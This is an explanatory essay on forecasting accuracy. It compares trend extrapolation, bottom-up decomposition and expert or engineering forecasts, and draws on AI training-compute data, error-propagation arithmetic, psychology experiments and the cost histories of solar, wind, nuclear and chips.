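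### Why a larger dataset gave a slower rate

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems and found that compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, or grew 4.3-fold a year. For the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 systems, which roughly matches OpenAI's result.

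But their 95% interval for the doubling time in that period runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, or about 4-fold to 20-fold growth a year. That range includes Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold. The early data were compatible with a much slower trend, which the single figure of 3.4 months did not show.

Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other is that companies with large budgets started a second, higher trend in late 2015, so a line fitted to all the systems was too steep because it rose from the lower group to the upper one. They prefer the second explanation, partly because it fits the later data better. Within the upper group, compute doubled only every 9.9 months.

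This account depends on which systems belong in the upper group. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them by eye and then set a numerical threshold to match, which makes the split easier to doubt. The exact threshold matters little, though, since three cut-offs gave doubling times between 10.3 and 11.6 months for 2016 to 2022.

### The overshoot after five years

Training compute grows about 200,000-fold in five years at the 2018 rate of 11.5-fold a year, but only 3,125-fold at fivefold a year. If growth is actually fivefold, a five-year forecast at the 2018 rate would be about 64 times too high, even if it started from the right level.

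The extrapolation would have been much worse measured against the largest actual runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. According to figures that Sevilla and colleagues take from Lyzhov, GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts the record in May 2018 at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Five years of growth at OpenAI's rate would have raised the record to 4 × 10²⁸. The largest known run in May 2023 was GPT-4's, at 2 × 10²⁵, so the extrapolation would have been too high by a factor of about 2,000. The record had grown 100-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, partly because AlphaGo Zero had used far more compute than other systems of its time.

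Under the simple formula, with *σ* = 0.3 and the five yearly changes that OpenAI's data cover, a five-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of only 2.6. So either the growth rate changed or 0.3 was far too low for this series.

There is some reason to suspect the second. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. In their data, *σ* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. By that rule, a *σ* of 0.3 corresponds to improvement of about 1.45-fold a year, while 11.5-fold growth would have a *σ* of 1.9 and a typical five-year error factor of nearly 400. Applying the rule to 11.5-fold growth goes well beyond their evidence, since their fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved 2.3-fold a year, and they studied costs rather than compute. Still, using a *σ* from a slowly improving technology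 to forecast a fast one will probably make the range too narrow.

### Series, start date and inclusion rule

The formula applies to a given data series, but an AI forecaster usually has several to choose from. Using data to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest training runs when released, had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010. Under Sevilla and colleagues' definition of large models, the growth rate in the same database is 3.7-fold a year.

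Epoch AI also finds that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year without AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, or 3.3-fold with them. Either choice is defensible, because the two programs were among the largest training runs of their time but spent most of their compute on simulated games, which makes them poor guides to language models.

When a group of models is catching up to the largest AI systems, its measured growth rate depends on the start date. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but these models started well below the largest AI systems and reached their level around 2020. Since then, training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. A forecaster who extended the 9.5-fold rate would have assumed that growth from catching up could continue after the gap had closed.

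The forecast also depends on which series is extrapolated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports 2.5-fold yearly growth for the leading machines, which is only about half the pace of training compute on a logarithmic scale. Training compute can grow faster than the machines because developers also train for longer.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
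| 15 selected systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5x | 200,000x |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5x | 77,000x |
| Ten largest runs at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 4,200x |
| Leading language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 3,100x |
| Ten largest at release, without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 1,300x |
| Ten largest at release, with AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 3.3x | 390x |
| Leading AI supercomputers | Report of 2025 | 2.5x | 100x |

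Even among the rows for training compute, the five-year results differ by a factor of about 500. This spread is wider than the disagreement among careful forecasters today, because the two fastest rates come from a boom and a catch-up period that have both ended. In 2018 and 2020, nobody could be sure that growth would slow.

In one test, Epoch AI used only data from before GPT-3's release in May 2020 and found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, respectively, for the largest training run of December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used 5 × 10²⁵. The first forecast is too low by a factor of 2.8 and the second too high by a factor of 5, and they differ only in which models were used to calculate the growth rate.

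Some choices make little difference. In a separate breakdown of training compute, Epoch AI found similar growth rates using the top 5, 10 or 15 models and starting in 2017, 2018 or 2019. A forecaster can run such checks in an afternoon, and the spread of the results is a useful minimum width for the forecast range.

### When the growth rate itself changes

None of these checks can detect a future change in the trend, but Epoch AI's breakdown of growth in training compute suggests where one might come from. Since 2018, training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year, made up of roughly 1.4-fold growth in speed per chip, 1.7-fold in the number of chips and 1.5-fold in training time.

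Training time cannot keep growing like that. In another analysis, Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worth their cost and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year. A forecast that extended the old trend would be too high by a factor of eight after five years. Developers might respond by adding chips faster, so the slowdown isn't certain.

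One remedy is to include a change of trend in the forecast. In an earlier projection, Epoch AI simulated many futures in which compute at first doubles about every six months, then slows to the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. It assumed the switch would come after 8 to 18 years. In the ten years between the earliest and latest switch, compute would grow about a million-fold at the fast rate and 32-fold at the slow one, so the assumed date of the switch can affect the result far more than the fitted growth rate does.

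## How do errors in a chain of assumptions add up?

A trend forecast can be wrong because of an error in one growth rate, whereas a bottom-up forecast may have five or ten inputs, each of which can be wrong. Whether the extra inputs make it less accurate depends on how large their errors are and how much those errors cancel out.

### From input errors to total error

Suppose a forecast is the product of *n* inputs, *X*₁ × *X*₂ × … × *Xₙ*. On a logarithmic scale, the error of the whole forecast is the sum of the errors of its inputs,

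*d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*

and its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is

Var(*d*) = Σ Var(*dᵢ*) + 2 Σ Cov(*dᵢ*, *dⱼ*)

The second sum covers each pair of inputs once. The covariance of two errors is positive if they tend to go in the same direction and negative if they tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, every covariance is zero and only the variances remain.

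Take five inputs, each with a typical error (one standard deviation) of a factor of 1.5, or 0.405 in logarithms. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.405 = 0.907, which is a factor of 2.5. If all five inputs err together, it is 5 × 0.405 = 2.03, a factor of 7.6. Most real cases lie somewhere in between:

| Correlation between each pair of errors | Combined error factor |
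|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 7.6 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between errors, which a forecaster could easily overlook, makes a clear difference to the total error. For example, AI 2027 multiplies chip production by the leading company's share of the chips, and a surge in spending could raise both.

Errors can also offset each other. Suppose a forecaster knows a site's power supply but wrongly assumes that it runs Nvidia's GB200 chips instead of H100s. The assumed speed per chip is then about 2.5 times too high, but the assumed number of chips is too low because each GB200 needs more power. By Epoch AI's figures, the estimate of the site's computing power is only about 1.75 times too high.

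When a forecast multiplies its inputs together, a bias they share compounds. If each of five inputs is 10% too high, the forecast is 61% too high (1.1⁵ = 1.61). With ten inputs, the same bias would make it 2.6 times the true value. Independent errors of 10% in either direction would partly cancel, so a five-input forecast would typically be off by only about 24%.

### Errors in the level and in the growth rate

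Many forecasts multiply a starting level *L* by a yearly growth factor *g* for *T* years. In logarithms, the result is

ln *L* + *T* ln *g*

An error in the growth rate compounds each year, while an error in the starting level changes the forecast by the same factor throughout. Growth of 2.25-fold and 2.6-fold a year gives results that differ by a factor of 1.16 after one year, 1.5 after three and 4.2 after ten. Misjudging today's chip stock by a factor of 1.5 therefore causes a larger error than this gap in growth rates for nearly three years, and a smaller one after that. The trend error formula has a *τ*² term because errors in the growth rate accumulate in this way.

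The two errors may also be correlated, as in the drift method, where one overestimated latest value raises both.

Some of the error in one-year forecasts of US gross national product came from misjudging its current level. *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) cites two estimates of that share, one of about 20% and one of 40%.

Their own test used sales by American hotels and motels. The Department of Commerce first estimated 1968 sales at $7.3 billion, but had cut this to $6.5 billion by 1971. Averaging such early estimates with those from a statistical model reduced the typical error in estimates of the current level from 10.5% to 4.4%. Forecasts extrapolated from the better starting levels had an average error of 6.2%, down from 11.2%.

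When Tessier and Armstrong forecast the change with a statistical model instead of extrapolating it, better estimates of the starting level more than halved the error one year ahead but made no difference at four years. This fits the formula, but better starting levels still improved the extrapolated forecasts at four years, and the test had only 28 overlapping forecasts.

AI forecasters face a similar problem. By Epoch AI's estimates, a forecaster who assumes every chip sold by the end of 2025 was already running starts with a figure 1.25 to 1.67 times too high.

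### What single values hide

Multiplying five best guesses gives a single number that doesn't show how far off the result could be, which matters to someone deciding how many power stations to build. If the errors in the five inputs above are independent and lognormal, the outcome has a 22% chance of being more than double the central estimate. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the chance is 37%.

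*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an extreme example about the search for alien civilizations. Nine hypothetical factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance of intelligent life arising at any one star. If every factor is set to its midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations. Under the same assumption, the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

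They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each factor at random from its range, multiplying the results and repeating this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21% of the runs. The average number of civilizations was still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulled it up, and the median was only about nine.

Sensitivity analysis can show which inputs cause most of the uncertainty. In its simplest form, the forecaster changes one input at a time across its plausible range and records how much the result moves. For a product of independent inputs, each input's share of the total variance gives the same information. Consider a hypothetical estimate of a training run for which the number of chips comes from a rumour:

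| Input | Typical error factor | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.0 | 82% |
| Training time | 1.3 | 12% |
| Utilization | 1.2 | 6% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.05 | Under 1% |

The combined error factor is 2.15. Learning the exact training time would lower it only to 2.05, while confirming the number of chips would lower it to 1.4. Sandberg and colleagues find that uncertainty is even more concentrated in one input in the search for alien life. They put the uncertainty about how often life begins on suitable planets at 200 orders of magnitude or more. The next most uncertain input, how long detectable civilizations last, covers about eight. Bio Anchors, a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, also has a dominant input, the computation needed to train such a system.

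Changing one input at a time can understate the risk if several inputs tend to move together. In that case, it is better to test a scenario, such as a spending slump that cuts both chip orders and the leading company's share.

### When splitting a problem helps

A forecast with many parts can still be more accurate than a direct estimate if people know much more about the parts than about the whole. Suppose a direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3. A forecast built from five equally uncertain, independent parts will do better if each part has an error factor below about 1.63. If the errors all move together, the limit is about 1.25.

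Psychologists have tested this on people who had little idea of the answer. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) first reanalysed two older experiments. In one, direct estimates of six large, unfamiliar quantities were typically wrong by a factor of 99, while estimates built from parts were wrong by a factor of 3. For five quantities that were more familiar, splitting the question increased the error factor from 1.8 to 2.3.

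They then ran a new experiment with 280 people, who estimated ten quantities either directly or in parts:

| Quantity | True value | Error factor, direct | Error factor, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wheat harvest, bushels a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Men's trousers made in the US a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| US car accidents a year | 24 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in the US a year | 23 million | 20 | 16 |
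| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 17 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting an estimate into parts helped with five of the six large quantities, but with only one of the four small ones. It worked especially badly for the immigration question, whose parts were no easier to estimate than the total and had errors that were not independent. One part also required the US population, which people typically misjudged by a factor of about two.

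MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement for the large quantities, but they got this figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large. The gains for shoes and trousers were too small to be statistically significant.

Calibration improved much less. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who broke the estimate into parts expected 33%, and 9% were. They were slightly less overconfident only because they expected fewer of their answers to be close.

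In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor later similarly advised splitting a problem only if you can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. MacGregor also warned that correlated errors are especially harmful when the parts are multiplied.

Other evidence is more favourable to splitting. Tessier and Armstrong cite a review that found 16 studies of the method. Splitting improved accuracy in all 16, and reduced error by an average of 35% in the eight that measured the reduction. This average can hide individual failures such as the immigration question, so a forecaster can't use it to decide which problems to split.

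These experiments have limited bearing on forecasts of AI computing power. MacGregor and Armstrong compared splitting with guessing, and their participants estimated facts they could have looked up. An AI forecaster usually has past data on the total, so the alternative to splitting is fitting a trend to that data. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum studied a more similar case in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*. They split time series, such as airline revenues and highway safety data, into parts with different causes. Splitting cut the typical forecast error by more than half across nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for it, and made little difference for three series that did not.

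### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some forecasts multiply probabilities rather than quantities. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying the six probabilities gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination.

Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, used Silver's forecast about Trump as an example in a 2016 Facebook post on what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. By then Trump had passed four of the forecast's six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

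Yudkowsky gives three reasons why such calculations come out too low. Forecasters may fail to make each probability conditional on success at every earlier stage. Someone who has imagined Trump winning four stages should expect him to be a much stronger candidate at the fifth, and Yudkowsky thinks people rarely adjust enough. Forecasters may also treat a stage as essential when the outcome could happen without it. Finally, people avoid probabilities near 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 98% give 82%.

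Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the estimate already used conditional probabilities and that there was only one likely route to success. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having already seen several surprising successes, but defended the method in general. For example, businesses routinely estimate the share of visitors who will become customers by multiplying the shares that complete each step. Kaufman writes that this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

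There is little evidence on how well the method works. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions more accurately when they worked through conditional probabilities, but these were not forecasts. The blogger niplav (2024) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to forecast 100 questions both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. The average log score (closer to zero is better) was −0.44 for direct answers and −0.21 for multiplied stages. niplav had expected the opposite, but the instructions for direct answers allowed no reasoning, so the gain may have come from longer reasoning.

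Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid if every stage is necessary and each probability is correctly conditioned on the earlier stages succeeding. Correlation affects this product differently from a product of quantities. Suppose a forecast of chip supply requires packaging, memory and power to keep pace with demand, and each has a 70% chance of doing so. The chance that all three will is 34% if they are independent, but it could be close to 70% if the same investment boom would pay for all three.

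Multiplying quantities, such as chips and speed, does not in itself bias a forecast downward. But a forecaster who cautiously reduces each of five inputs by 10% will end up 41% below the original estimate.

### Missing parts and late projects

The error formula covers only the inputs that a forecaster has thought to include, and people are poor at noticing what is missing. *Fault Trees* reports that people in experiments were "quite insensitive" to what researchers had left out of fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Participants also judged a cause to be more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, write that when branches are removed, people do not move all of those branches' probability to the "all other" branch.

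When a forecast of computing power leaves something out, it is often a loss, such as installation delays, broken chips or failed training runs, and the forecast is then too high. But a forecaster can also overlook something that raises the total, such as a new supplier.

Leaving delays out of a forecast is one possible cause of the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students' best guesses averaged 34 days, but those who finished took 56 on average. Their estimates assuming everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within their own worst-case estimate.

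The estimates were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). In another study by the same researchers, the bias disappeared when people had to connect their forecasts to relevant past experiences.

Planners can do the same with large projects. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a method that starts with the range of results from similar past projects, then compares the new project with them. For a data centre, this would mean checking how late earlier data centres were before trusting the builder's schedule. *Planning Fallacy* recommends a similar approach for projects that broadly resemble earlier ones, which limits its use when each new AI site is far larger than the last.

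An aggregate trend often includes these losses. For example, the growth of completed training runs already reflects past construction delays, breakdowns and abandoned projects, even if the forecaster doesn't know about them. But a trend in chip sales does not include installation delays, because companies record sales before the chips start running.

The effect of installation delays on a forecast depends on whether the share of chips waiting to be installed is changing. If the total number of chips sold triples every year and installation always takes four months, about 69% of the chips sold are running at any time. A trend fitted to sales then gives the right growth rate for running capacity but overstates its level. If power shortages stretch the delay to eight months, the share falls to 48%, and a trend fitted to running chips from when the delay was four months will predict about 1.4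 times the actual running capacity.

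## Which method did better on energy technologies and computer chips?

Energy technologies and computer chips have decades of cost data, so researchers can compare many old forecasts with what happened. In energy, simple trends have usually come closer to the outcome than expert judgement, and their forecast ranges have contained it more often. But expert surveys are not engineering models, and trends have a less consistent advantage in the few tests that include such models.

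### Wright's law and Moore's law

Forecasters usually extrapolate a falling cost using either Moore's law or Wright's law. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers also apply it to any cost that falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. Theodore Wright proposed the law in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture.

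If *y* is the logarithm of cost and *x* the logarithm of cumulative production, the two laws are:

Moore's law: *yₜ* = *y₀* + *μt*

Wright's law: *yₜ* = *y₀* + *ωxₜ*

The learning rate is 1 − 2^*ω*, so a learning rate of 20% corresponds to an *ω* of −0.32.

When cumulative production grows at a steady rate, *x* rises by the same amount *r* every year, and the laws give identical forecasts with *μ* = *ωr*. For example, if the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production grows 30% a year, costs fall 8% a year under either law. The forecasts diverge only when that growth rate changes. If it rises to 60% a year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall 14% a year. After ten years, a forecast that still assumed an 8% annual fall would be about twice as high as the one from Wright's law.

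Wright's law is a small step towards a bottom-up forecast because it separates how fast production will grow from how much costs will respond to that growth. Both parts can be wrong. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, reproduce a review in which 13 studies of solar power found learning rates from 10% to 47%. If production grew tenfold, costs would fall by 30% at the lowest rate and 88% at the highest.

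Even with an agreed learning rate, a forecaster has to decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. Forecasts differ materially depending on whether the forecaster assumes that manufacturers learn from the production of other designs or from production in other regions.

### Hindcasts of dozens of technologies

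*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to test six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each technology.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. A formula based on annual production did worse over short periods. Adding inputs improved the formulas' fit to past data but not their forecasts. A formula combining annual and cumulative production did worse over long periods, which the researchers attribute to its extra parameter. The formula combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

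Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. As an example of the likely errors, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

These tests also favored Wright's law. It gives the cost at a certain level of production, and the researchers used the production figures that later occurred, which a real forecaster would not have. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) did the same with 51 products and found that the two laws performed about equally well. Someone forecasting the cost in a particular year would also have to predict production, and errors in that prediction could easily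 cancel out the small advantage that Nagy and colleagues found.

The laws performed so similarly because production of most products had grown smoothly. Lafond and colleagues show that Wright's law does better when production growth fluctuates, because the fluctuations make it easier to estimate precisely how cost responds to production. Wright's law is also more useful for policy, because a government can use it to estimate how much cheaper solar panels would become if it paid for more of them. That estimate assumes that greater production causes the lower costs, but part of the relationship may exist because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

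Farmer and Lafond tested only time trends, and checked whether the errors were as large as their formula predicted. Using historical data, they made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only five past yearly changes. Without an allowance for autocorrelation, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones, so a forecaster who relied on it would have been overconfident. With the allowance, which they had chosen to fit these same forecasts, the spread of errors closely matched the formula's predictions.

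The researchers found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but far fewer technologies had enough data for these tests. Errors shrank as the researchers used more past data, up to the maximum they tested, which was 16 yearly changes. This suggests that most growth rates were stable enough for old data to remain useful.

The choice of technologies may make trend extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over the whole period, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results do not depend much on which data they include, but their test still mainly covers technologies that kept getting cheaper.

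### Experts against models

Meng, Way and colleagues (*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, 2021) compared models of this kind with expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists estimate a future value and usually give a range. They used four models, some based on time and others on the amount of a technology installed. For each model, they made hindcasts from various past years and compared them with actual costs in 2019. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead.

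The comparison covered six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). The models' 90% ranges contained the outcome much more often than the experts' did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies.

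Both approaches still forecast too little progress, with central estimates that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which a trend fitted to earlier data would not have reflected. The models' wider ranges made them better calibrated but did not correct this bias.

Six technologies is a small sample. If the two methods were equally good, one chosen in advance would still come closer on at least five of the six about one time in nine. The six were also not independent, since some of the same policies affected several of them. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in most cases.

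The comparison was also slightly uneven because the experts made their forecasts in advance, while the researchers produced the model forecasts later, when they already knew that simple cost trends had done well elsewhere. The models did not use later data, but hindsight could have influenced which models the researchers chose to test.

Wind power costs fell much faster than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser and colleagues, 2021). When Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey, experts expected costs to fall a further 37% to 49% by 2050, which would make them half what the earlier group had forecast.

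The 2015 survey was partly bottom-up. Gambhir and colleagues explain that it asked about five inputs to the cost of wind power: construction cost, operating cost, output, project life and the cost of capital. By design, it did not ask experts to tie their answers to policy, research or the number of turbines built. Wiser and colleagues later suggested that the experts had underestimated how much competitive auctions would push companies to cut prices and build larger turbines.

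Detailed technical knowledge did not obviously help. In the same survey, people who claimed expertise in wind markets or cost analysis were more optimistic than those who specialized in wind systems or their parts. Since costs fell faster than expected, the more optimistic group's forecasts were probably closer.

Experts may also avoid forecasts that sound extreme. Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. This is a fall of about 15% a year, which sounds much less dramatic.

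Asking people to consider more causes may improve their calibration. Gambhir and colleagues describe an experiment in which 133 people answered questions about electric and self-driving vehicles. The researchers asked some of them to consider policy, economic and social factors, and those people gave wider ranges for future values and were less overconfident about current ones.

### What engineering models add

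Trend extrapolations that beat experts' forecasts might not beat a good engineering model. In an engineering assessment, analysts divide a technology's cost into parts, such as materials, factory equipment, processing and finance, and work out how technical changes would affect each. An expert answering a survey may do something similar mentally, or may just estimate the total.

Engineering forecasts of energy costs, like those for AI chips, usually mix methods, because analysts use expert judgement or trends to project each part.

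Direct tests are scarce. One of the few concerns solar panels. Candelise (2012), in *Cost Methodologies Project*, reproduces five pairs of forecasts made before 2000, each with an engineering estimate and an estimate from an experience curve, which is another name for Wright's law. Dividing the actual selling price by each forecast gives the size of the miss:

| Forecast made in | Forecast for | Actual price ÷ engineering forecast | Actual price ÷ experience-curve forecast |
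|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1986 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| 1985 | 1988 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1985 | 1992 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 1986 | 2000 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 1996 | 2000 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

The engineering forecasts were all much too low, by a factor of five on average (a geometric mean). The experience curves were closer in three cases and further off in two, and missed by a factor of 3.2 on average. Much of their modest advantage comes from the near-perfect forecast made in 1996.

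The comparison has other weaknesses. The first row was a target, and targets tend to be more ambitious than forecasts. The forecasts were also for production costs, while the actual figures were selling prices. Candelise argues that the gap is too large for manufacturers' profit margins to explain.

After 2000, both methods became too pessimistic, but the engineering forecast may have done better. In 2007, a European research plan used an engineering assessment to project that ordinary silicon panels would cost €1 per watt to make by 2013. A 2005 study used an experience curve to project $1 per watt by 2023. Manufacturers were already close to $1 by 2012, so the engineering forecast was only slightly late, while the experience curve was late by about a decade. However, the test was not equal, because the experience curve looked 18 years ahead and the engineering forecast looked only six.

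A shortage of purified silicon complicated forecasts. Demand for solar panels jumped in the mid-2000s, and the price of silicon rose from $50 a kilogram to more than $500 in 2008. Panel prices, which had been falling, began to rise. After silicon production caught up, the average price of silicon panels fell by more than 45% between mid-2010 and March 2012.

A component forecaster who followed silicon factories might have seen the shortage coming, which was impossible from past panel prices alone. But they would also have needed to judge how quickly new factories would end it, since treating the shortage as permanent would have led to a large error in the other direction.

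For offshore wind, Gambhir and colleagues compared forecasts from a learning curve, an expert survey and an engineering assessment with actual costs since 2014. Costs fell faster than in any of the three forecasts. The engineering assessment, a British government study from 2012, covered turbines, foundations, power cables, installation and maintenance, but excluded planning, supply chains and finance.

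Some of those exclusions mattered, because competition, larger scale and project finance all contributed to the fall in costs, according to Gambhir and colleagues. However, they compared British engineering estimates with worldwide costs, so part of the apparent error may come from the difference in location.

Experts' knowledge of a technology's parts may work better when they don't have to turn it into a price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex each part of a technology was and how much builders had to customize it. They then used the answers to select a range of learning rates from existing technologies.

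When Sievert and colleagues checked the method on two kinds of solar power and on onshore wind, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. They ran this check after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. It still suggests that it is sensible to have experts describe the technology and to take the rate of progress from data on similar technologies.

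More detailed models exist, but good tests of their forecasts are harder to find. The American laboratory NLR (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory) has used bottom-up models of solar panel manufacturing since 2010 to explain why costs fall. It also publishes roadmaps of possible future cost reductions.

The laboratory also publishes separate annual cost projections. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) compared the editions since 2015 with actual American costs. The solar projections improved over time but still lagged behind the market, and the wind projections often underestimated how steeply costs would fall.

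A broader review, *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion from more than 150 scenarios in 40 studies of solar, wind and batteries. Most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to current costs. Projected 2050 construction costs for large solar plants in the United States were 30% higher than current ones.

Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues also found that battery cost projections were too high, which shows that forecasters still expected too little progress after many years of corrections. We cannot tell from this result whether trends or engineering models forecast better, because the studies took their cost assumptions from many sources and methods.

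### When costs rise instead

Forecasts of American nuclear costs, by contrast, were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, according to an earlier study that Farmer and Lafond cite. While the price of solar modules fell more than 2,000-fold between 1956 and 2013, the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants generally rose by a factor of two or three.

More recent forecasts also underestimated nuclear costs. When Gambhir and colleagues compared forecasts from the three methods with actual construction costs over the past decade, costs had risen faster than in any of the forecasts. Builders had changed designs from plant to plant, and reactors had become larger and more complicated. Participants in the expert survey had also been told to assume favourable regulation, so their forecasts left out one likely source of extra cost.

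Trend extrapolation did not produce good forecasts here either. Forecasters who use a learning curve normally assume that experience makes a technology cheaper, which is a bad assumption for an industry where each project is different and skilled builders may leave between projects. A simple time trend could have predicted the rising costs, but only if forecasters had been willing to extend an increase that most people in the industry expected to reverse.

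The size of each unit may help explain why the errors went in different directions. Factories make solar panels by the million and can improve the process after each batch, whereas a company may build only a few nuclear plants in a decade. Gambhir and colleagues cite research that found faster learning for smaller units and for products that need less customization. Meng and colleagues similarly found that model forecasts of 2030 costs were lower than expert forecasts for more modular technologies and higher for less modular ones.

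AI infrastructure includes mass-produced chips, but also very large data centres, which are construction projects that each need their own site, permits and power connection. A forecaster who learned from solar panels to expect rapid progress could be right about the chips but too optimistic about when the data centres will open.

### Did engineers know when chip trends would end?

For decades, extending the trend worked well for chips. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor prices fell by 39% a year over 38 years, or nearly 150-fold in a decade. A ten-year forecast based on ten years of past changes, with their preferred allowance for autocorrelation, would typically be wrong by a factor of about 4, which is a large error but far smaller than the error from assuming no change.

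Solar prices were steadier than transistor prices but fell more slowly. At about 10% a year, they would drop 2.7-fold in a decade, and the same formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.4. The transistor trend was therefore much more informative, even though its errors were larger.

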